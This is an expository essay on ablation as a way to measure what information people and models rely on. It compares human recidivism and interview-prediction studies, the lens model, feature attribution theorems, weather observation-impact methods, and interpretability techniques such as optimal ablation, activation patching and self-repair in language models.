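Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked people online to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. One group of 400 also saw the defendant's race, while another 400 did not. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reports results for the majority vote of the twenty people who judged each defendant. The majority was right 67.0% of the time without race and 66.5% with it, and the AUC was 0.709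 in both cases.

Participants may not have needed the race label because other facts acted as proxies for it, such as the criminal records that Dressel mentions in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*. Or those who saw the label may have ignored it. In either case, removing race would not change their accuracy.

To find out whether people use the race label, an investigator can change the race and keep the rest of the description the same. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020) showed 1,600 people twenty descriptions each, using three versions of the descriptions. One version had the race label and a photograph of a Black person, another had the label and a photograph of a white person, and the third gave no race. Participants predicted a new crime for 54.0% of the defendants shown as Black and 55.0% of those shown as white.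 Changing race alone therefore hardly affected the average prediction, although larger effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Some participants may also have guessed that the study was about race and corrected for it.

Even if people make little use of the race label, their errors can differ by race. When Dressel and Farid hid race, participants wrongly predicted a new crime for 46.7% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 31.1% of the white ones. The participants couldn't see race, so the gap must have come from the other facts in the descriptions. The gap doesn't show that they used those facts to guess a defendant's race.

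Mallari and colleagues also ran a between-group version, with 400 people in each condition:

| Information about race | Defendants predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| Label | 55.1% |
| Photograph | 54.8% |
| Label and photograph | 53.1% |

In the between-group version, hiding the label and photograph raised the share of predicted reoffenders by 1.6 points. In the within-person version, it lowered the share to 53.4%, below the figure for either race. Mallari and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. People in the within-person version saw faces just before and after the descriptions without them, and may have kept thinking of the defendants as individuals. Their page also showed an icon with the words "Image Unavailable" in place of the photograph, while the between-group version had only text. The icon is a replacement value, and people may have drawn conclusions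 from it. The two versions also used different mixes of defendants, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

### Feedback and base rates

Dressel and Farid told participants after every prediction whether they had been right. Those who couldn't see race therefore had fifty chances to learn to predict without it, which makes the experiment more like a refitted ablation. Mallari and colleagues gave no such feedback in their between-group version, and accuracy was still almost the same without race (62.5%) as with a race label (62.6%). Learning from feedback doesn't seem to explain the original result.

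In other settings, feedback matters a great deal. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, some with feedback and some without. The predictions covered two outcomes for the same defendants. They also compared the participants with COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

| Outcome | Share of defendants | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
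|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% correct | 62% correct | 65% correct |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% correct | 60% correct | 89% correct |

Removing the feedback cost 2 points for the common outcome and 23 points for the rare one. Participants without feedback predicted far too many violent crimes, although Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Someone who had always answered "no" would have been right 89% of the time. People evidently found it easier to learn the base rate from experience than from a stated number. (The figures with feedback come from the last ten of each person's fifty predictions, after most of the learning had taken place.)

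Lin and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about each defendant. With two other datasets, they added facts such as employment and drinking, which made a statistical model better at ranking defendants by risk but hardly helped the participants. In one of these datasets, 80% of the defendants who went back to prison were in the half that the model ranked as riskiest, compared with 58% for the participants' ranking. An ablation on the participants alone would have suggested that the extra facts had almost no predictive value.

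### An interview that made predictions worse

Extra information can also make judgements worse. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had 76 university students interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for a semester. The interviewers also received the student's average grade from earlier semesters, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor. Then 68 of them predicted a second student's average without an interview, using only the written information.

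The interviewers' predictions correlated at 0.31 with the actual grades when they had conducted an interview, and at 0.61 when they had not. Copying the earlier grade would have given 0.65. Removing the interview made the same people more accurate, much as removing the news improved the language models whose predictions shifted too much in response to it.

To test whether the content of the interview mattered, Dana and colleagues also included a condition in which the interviewee secretly began to answer at random halfway through. The interviewer could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee chose between them using the first letters of the last two words of the question. The interviewers didn't notice, and they rated these interviews as at least as informative as honest ones. Their predictions were no less accurate either, so the honest answers had apparently added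 nothing useful.

The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the correlations suggest. Participants always made the prediction with an interview first, so practice may have helped the prediction without one. The study also contained only seven different semester grades, so the correlations could easily change with other students. In a second study, participants watched interviews that other people conducted. Dana and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much an interview weakened the link between predictions and actual grades. The estimate was −0.28 in the first study (standard error 0.11) but only −0.02 in the second (0.12). This may be because earlier grades predicted the new ones less well in the second study, with a correlation of about 0.37 across its eight semester grades, so the interview had less useful information to distract people from.

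### Working out what people used without removing it

An investigator can also estimate how people use information by studying many of their judgements. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement with what he called the lens model. A person can't observe the outcome directly and must infer it from cues, as one sees an object through a lens. To apply the model, researchers usually fit two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the outcomes, and its weights show how informative each cue is. The other predicts the person's judgements, and its weights show how strongly those judgements follow each cue. A later formula connects the two with the person's accuracy:

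*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r*ₐ is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. *R*ₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes, and *R*ₛ how well they predict the judgements. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it is high when the person weights the cues in the right proportions. *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. A positive *C* suggests that the person is using valid information missing from the list of cues, or using the listed cues in a valid way that a linear regression can't capture.

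The formula helps explain how the interview could have done harm. If earlier grades are the only cue, *G* is 1. In the first study, *R*ₑ was 0.65. Across the three interview conditions, the correlation between predictions and earlier grades ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 and averaged 0.58. The first term is then 0.65 × 0.58 = 0.38. The actual correlation between predictions and outcomes was only 0.31, so the second term must have been about −0.07. Whatever the interviewers added to the earlier grades didn't improve their predictions, and may have made them slightly worse.

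Without an interview, the correlation was 0.61. If the second term was zero, *R*ₛ was 0.61/0.65, or about 0.94, so people followed the earlier grades very closely. The interview seems to have made them rely less on a good cue and more on impressions of no value. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different conditions, but the ablation alone couldn't have distinguished a person who ignored the grades from one who used them and then added a bad guess.

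A lens analysis doesn't disturb the person, so it avoids carry-over and guesses about what is missing, but its estimated weights are imprecise when cues overlap. When two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.9²)). If the market price and the bookmaker's odds nearly always agree, hundreds of forecasts may not be enough to tell which of them the forecaster copies. The investigator can invent cases in which the two disagree, but people may treat strange cases differently from ordinary ones. The method can also miss anything the investigator didn't record, such as an interviewee's tone of voice. Even accurate weights describe only how a person judges with every cue available, not how she would judge after losing one.

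Asking people what they used is much quicker than removing information, but people can misjudge which information will help them. In Tsay's first experiment, participants chose which kind of recording to receive before guessing the winners, and a correct guess earned them a bonus. Vogt and colleagues recount that 58.5% chose sound alone and 27.4% chose sound with video, even though adding video to the sound reduced the bonus. Silent video, which would have earned them the most, was the least popular choice.

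These choices show that people were wrong about which recording would help them predict the jury, but not that they were wrong about how they judge music. Participants who had both sources scored about as badly as those who had only sound, as we would expect if they relied on the sound, which most people say they do. A participant asked which source matters more may not notice whether the question is about which source they rely on or which one makes their predictions more accurate.

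In the interview study, people were wrong about the value of the information. Participants, including those who had received random answers, generally agreed that the interview had given them valuable information. In a third study, Dana and colleagues found that people would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

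## How does ablation compare with gradients, probes and interventions inside the network?

An investigator can study what a person relied on by removing information, examining many of their judgements, or asking them. With a neural network, an investigator can also read and change every number in its calculations. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Probes are used to look for information in the network's internal signals, and interventions change those signals to measure the effect on the output. The results of these methods often differ from those of an ablation, usually because they measure different things.

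### Tiny changes and complete removal

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Suppose a model's output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the input is 2. A small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but replacing the input with 0 lowers the output by 1. Similarly, a forecaster who treats any market price above 95% as certainty won't react if the price moves from 97% to 98%, but her forecast may change a lot if she loses the price.

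Integrated gradients, which Geiger and colleagues used on medical scans, partly bridges this difference. It follows a straight line from a reference point *b*, called the baseline, to the actual input *x*, and gives input *j* the score

(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × (average gradient for input *j* along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the effect of removal. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole line is in the flat region and the score is 0. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline, much as the result of an ablation depends on the choice of replacement value.

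The methods can also disagree about redundancy and synergy between two inputs. In the table, both inputs equal 1 and have a baseline of 0, and removal sets one input to 0. The two inputs always get the same score, so each cell shows one number.

| Model's output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Fall in output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs, up to a maximum of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
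| Product of the inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first model either input is enough, and in the second both are necessary. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both models, and so do Shapley values.

### What scores that add up cannot guarantee

Many people prefer integrated gradients or SHAP to plain gradients because the scores add up to a meaningful total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such scores can be useless for a common purpose, which is predicting how the output would respond if one input changed. Their result covers every method with two properties:

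- **Complete:** the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's credit score. The applicant has 600, and the baseline is 500. In one possible model, the chance of approval is 30% at 500 and 50% at 600, and it keeps rising. Another gives the same chances at those two scores, but its chance of approval peaks at 580 and is falling at 600. Any complete method must give the credit score an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both cases, so an applicant can't learn from that number whether a slightly higher score would help. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models with more inputs.

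The theorem considers one input, a range around its current value, and two competing descriptions of how the model behaves in that range, such as "rising" and "falling". A user applies a rule to the attribution scores to decide which description is true. The rule's chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, plus its chance on the falling model where it does worst, is at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

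The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range, and that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them you can tell from the scores how the output responds.

Users therefore can't conclude from a score of zero that a model ignores an input, or from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers made the first inference. Because some eligibility rules had Shapley values close to zero, the researchers concluded that those rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

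To see whether attribution methods do as badly on ordinary trained networks as in the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether the output was sensitive to an input and which way it would move. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero than with each input's minimum, but a user could not have known this in advance.

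Ablation wouldn't help the loan applicant either, since replacing 600 with 500 lowers the chance of approval by 20 points in both models. The reliable method is to run the model on the values in question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. A user needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect with 90% probability whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, a single pixel takes only five runs, so nearly all of the 20,000 are needed to test combinations of pixels.

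### Two ways to value a weather observation

Weather centres use both withholding and gradients on the same forecasting systems. Gelaro and Zhu (2009), in *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments*, compared the two on a NASA system. Every six hours, that system updates its picture of the atmosphere:

new estimate = previous forecast + *K* × (observations − what the previous forecast implied)

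*K* holds the weight of each observation. To measure the benefit of all the observations together, Gelaro and Zhu made two 24-hour forecasts, one from the new estimate and one from the previous forecast without the update, and compared their errors. They divided the difference among the observations with an adjoint model, a program that calculates gradients backwards through the forecast. This method is in effect integrated gradients with the previous forecast as the baseline and gradients taken at just two points, the previous forecast and the new estimate.

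One such calculation gives the impact of every observation, while withholding observations requires a new series of forecasts for each type. But the calculation relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate as errors grow. Gelaro and Zhu's scores added up to about 85% of the true benefit, and *The THORPEX observation impact Inter-comparison experiment* puts the method's useful limit at forecasts of one to three days.

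An invented example shows why the two methods can rank observations differently. Satellites A and B measure the temperature in one place, and a balloon measures it in another. The previous forecast has an expected squared error of 1 in both places. The expected squared error is also 1 for each satellite and 3 for the balloon. If all these errors are independent and the system weights the forecast and observations optimally, the new estimate's expected squared error is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the individual expected squared errors. That gives 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.333 in the first place and 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 in the second.

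| Observation | Share of the benefit, from gradients | Rise in error when withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite A | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Satellite B | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Balloon | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Gradients rank the satellites above the balloon, while withholding ranks the balloon first. The satellites together reduce the error by 0.667, and the gradient method credits each with half of that. When one satellite is withheld, however, the other partly compensates, so the error rises less. The gap between the two measures widens as observations are added. With ten observations as good as satellite A in one place, each is credited with reducing the error by 0.091, but withholding one raises the error by only 0.009.

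The table covers a single update. In a real experiment, researchers withhold the data for weeks, so the previous forecasts get worse too. If losing satellite A raised the error of the previous forecast in its region from 1 to 1.5, the new estimate would have an error of 1/(1/1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The loss from withholding A would then be 0.267, which puts A ahead of the balloon again. The gradient calculation doesn't include this accumulated loss, because it always starts from a previous forecast made with all the earlier observations. The remaining observations also get more weight when others are missing, and Gelaro and Zhu point out that this can make forecasts even worse in a system tuned for the complete set.

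Despite these differences, the two methods broadly agreed in practice. Gelaro and Zhu withheld eight sets of observations in July 2005 and January 2006. For most of the major observation types, the two methods gave consistent estimates of their impact on global forecasts, though they agreed less in the tropics. *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components* (Healy, Bormann and colleagues, 2024) also describes the two methods' results as largely consistent at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

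Gradient and ablation figures should still be interpreted differently. ECMWF used the gradient method to credit satellites with 78% of the short-range impact of observations in 2020/21. That is the satellites' share of the benefit from all observations together, and it doesn't imply that forecasts would lose 78% of that benefit without satellites.

Healy and colleagues call withholding the "gold standard", and *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) recommends it for checking methods that assume errors grow linearly. But the results of withholding depend on how researchers measure the error, since nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. In one experiment, researchers withheld all conventional observations, such as those from balloons and aircraft. The error of 12-hour wind forecasts rose by 40% when measured against ECMWF's operational estimate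 of the atmosphere, but by only 10% when measured against observations. The operational estimate uses the conventional observations, so it probably shares some errors with forecasts that also use them, which makes those forecasts look better than they are.

### Information that is present but unused

Gradients and ablation both measure effects on the output. A probe instead measures what information a network's internal signals contain. It is a simple model trained to predict some fact from those signals. Suppose a forecasting network has one signal for the market price and another for the news, and its output copies the price signal. A probe could predict the news perfectly from the other signal, even though deleting that signal wouldn't change any forecast. A probe can therefore show that information is present in a network without showing that the output depends on it. The networks that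 Gichoya and colleagues trained to recognise race in X-rays had the same limitation.

Attention weights can also mislead as a measure of importance. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, outputs a weighted average of the signals at those positions. Suppose a head gives one document a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and the signals it reads from them are 0 and 10. Its output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, all of which comes from the second document, despite its smaller weight. Deleting the first document would still raise the output to 10, because the second would then get all the weight. The weights alone therefore give neither the contribution of each document nor the effect of removing it. In a network with many layers, the signal at one word also contains information from earlier words, so a large weight on a word doesn't show where the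 information originally came from.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish finding concepts in a network's internal signals from finding out how the network uses those signals in later calculations. Testing whether the network uses a signal requires changing it.

### Removing part of a network

In a component ablation, researchers replace the output of one component, called its activation, while the network runs, and let the rest of the calculation continue. They commonly replace the activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input chosen at random, which is called resampling. These replacements correspond to the constants and shuffled values used to ablate inputs, and they can also create off-distribution combinations.

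Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that ablation can cause. Deletion removes information about the current input, and its effect is what the investigator wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, which may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with other signals and produce a state that never occurred in training.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

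*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[loss(prediction with the activation set to *a*, original prediction)]

They find this constant by starting from the average activation and adjusting it step by step with gradients. No other replacement that is independent of the current input can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss for a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them.

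Suppose an activation is −1 for half of the inputs and +1 for the other half, and the rest of the network squares it. The result is always 1, so the activation carries no useful information about the input. Replacing it with zero, which is also its average, changes the result to 0 and makes the activation look important. Optimal ablation replaces it with −1 or +1, which leaves the result unchanged.

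Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each prompt described one person giving something to another, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from using the average and 17.7% of that from resampling. If, as they argue, the excess is all spoofing, then at least two thirds of what the usual methods measured for a typical component was damage from the replacement. Resampling did roughly twice as much damage as using the average, much as shuffling did in the linear example.

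Optimal ablation can also hide the network's dependence on a component. If a component always outputs 5 and later layers depend on that value, the best constant is 5 and the measured loss is zero. That result is correct as a measure of how much information the component carries about the input, but zero ablation would show that the network fails without the component's output. Optimal ablation also compares the ablated model's predictions with the original ones, whether or not those were correct, so it measures how much the model relies on a component, not how much the component improves accuracy.

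### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a second prompt that differs from the first in a chosen way. For example, an investigator could give a language model two prompts about the same bill, with the same news but a market price of 80% in the first and 20% in the second. She would then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the forecast falls, the component passes on information that depends on the price.

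The choice of prompts limits what patching can detect. A component that handles only the news has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. Patching also needs closely matched prompts, which are easy to write for names and prices but much harder for general behaviour. Li and Janson consider patching probably the best earlier measure where suitable prompts exist. On the GPT-2 task, the ranking of components from optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from patching, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for both mean and resampling ablation.

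Patching every component takes one run per component. Multiplying each component's difference in activation by the gradient approximates the effect of each patch without a separate run for each one. However, the gradient is close to zero where the output has levelled off, so the approximation can underestimate a component's effect there.

### Later layers that compensate

A network can change its behaviour during an ablation even though its weights stay fixed. In GPT-2, some attention heads supply the recipient's name, and others do so mainly when the first group fails. Similarly, a forecaster might consult the bookmaker's odds only when the market price is missing. Hiding the price would then have little effect on her accuracy, even though she relies on it whenever it is available.

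McGrath and colleagues (2023), who named this self-repair the hydra effect, measured it by comparing two quantities:

- **Total effect:** the change in output when the investigator ablates a component and later layers respond normally.
- **Direct effect:** the change when the investigator ablates the component but holds later layers at the values they had before.

Suppose the output is the sum of two layers' contributions, 3 from the first and 0 from the second. If the first layer is ablated, its 3 is lost, but the second layer now contributes 2, so the output falls by only 1. The direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1, which means the second layer made up for two thirds of the loss. McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,208 factual prompts and found that direct effects were consistently larger than total effects. For the layer with the clearest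 pattern, later layers made up for about 69% of the direct loss.

A small total effect doesn't prove self-repair, because the component may have contributed little in the first place. An early test on tabular foundation models measured only total effects and interpreted a drop in performance followed by a recovery as self-repair. In 2026, other researchers measured both direct and total effects in four of these models, using 15 datasets and resampled activations. They found self-repair in 11% of layer-dataset combinations for one model and in 0 to 2% for the other three. More often, in 16 to 78% of combinations, neither effect was appreciable. Self-repair may therefore not be typical of tabular foundation models, although the test covered only binary classification.

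To check for such interactions with less computation, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest ablating a group of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects. A difference shows that the components interact, but not which ones or how. Interactions can also cancel out, as redundancy and synergy can, leaving no difference.

### Rankings that depend on the removal

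*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAttr, a method that tests many components together. At each training step, it picks a random number *k*, largely preserves the *k* components with the highest scores, and moves the others toward their activations on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. In the resulting ranking, the top *k* components should be sufficient to keep that answer for any *k*.

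Each ranking was tested by keeping only its top components, swapping the activations of all the others, and checking how often the model still preferred its original answer. The components are the attention heads and the larger blocks between them in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below average that rate over sets of different sizes, with extra weight on small sets. A perfect score is 1. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the line, and AttnLRP changes the rules for calculating gradients to suit attention.

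| Method | Four grammar tasks | Four arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 0.49–0.54 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48–0.54 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Expected gradients | 0.48–0.54 | 0.44–0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 0.43–0.50 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Activation difference × gradient | 0.42–0.50 | 0.02 |
| Random order | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.03 |

A single gradient works almost as well as the other methods on grammar but no better than chance on arithmetic. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a line, solve most of the problem. That would make sense if the output levels off as in the first example of this section. The failure also depends on the size of the components being ranked. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons, the single gradient scored 0.27 on addition and integrated gradients 0.51.

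MAttr trains on nearly the same task that the benchmark scores, so its good results there are unsurprising. A disagreement over one attention head in GPT-2 is more informative. A published analysis had identified the head as part of the mechanism for supplying names, and MAttr ranked it high, but it ranked among the lowest when Arora and colleagues swapped one component at a time. One would expect this if other heads can do the same job, because MAttr often removes those heads too.

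The methods ranked differently when Arora and colleagues set the removed activations to zero instead of swapping them. The gradient methods that had done well with swapped activations did much worse, and AttnLRP clearly beat expected gradients. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps zeroing many components puts the network in states it never reaches on real prompts, where ordinary gradients are unreliable. Anyone using such a benchmark to choose an attribution method should first check that the benchmark removes components the way they intend to.
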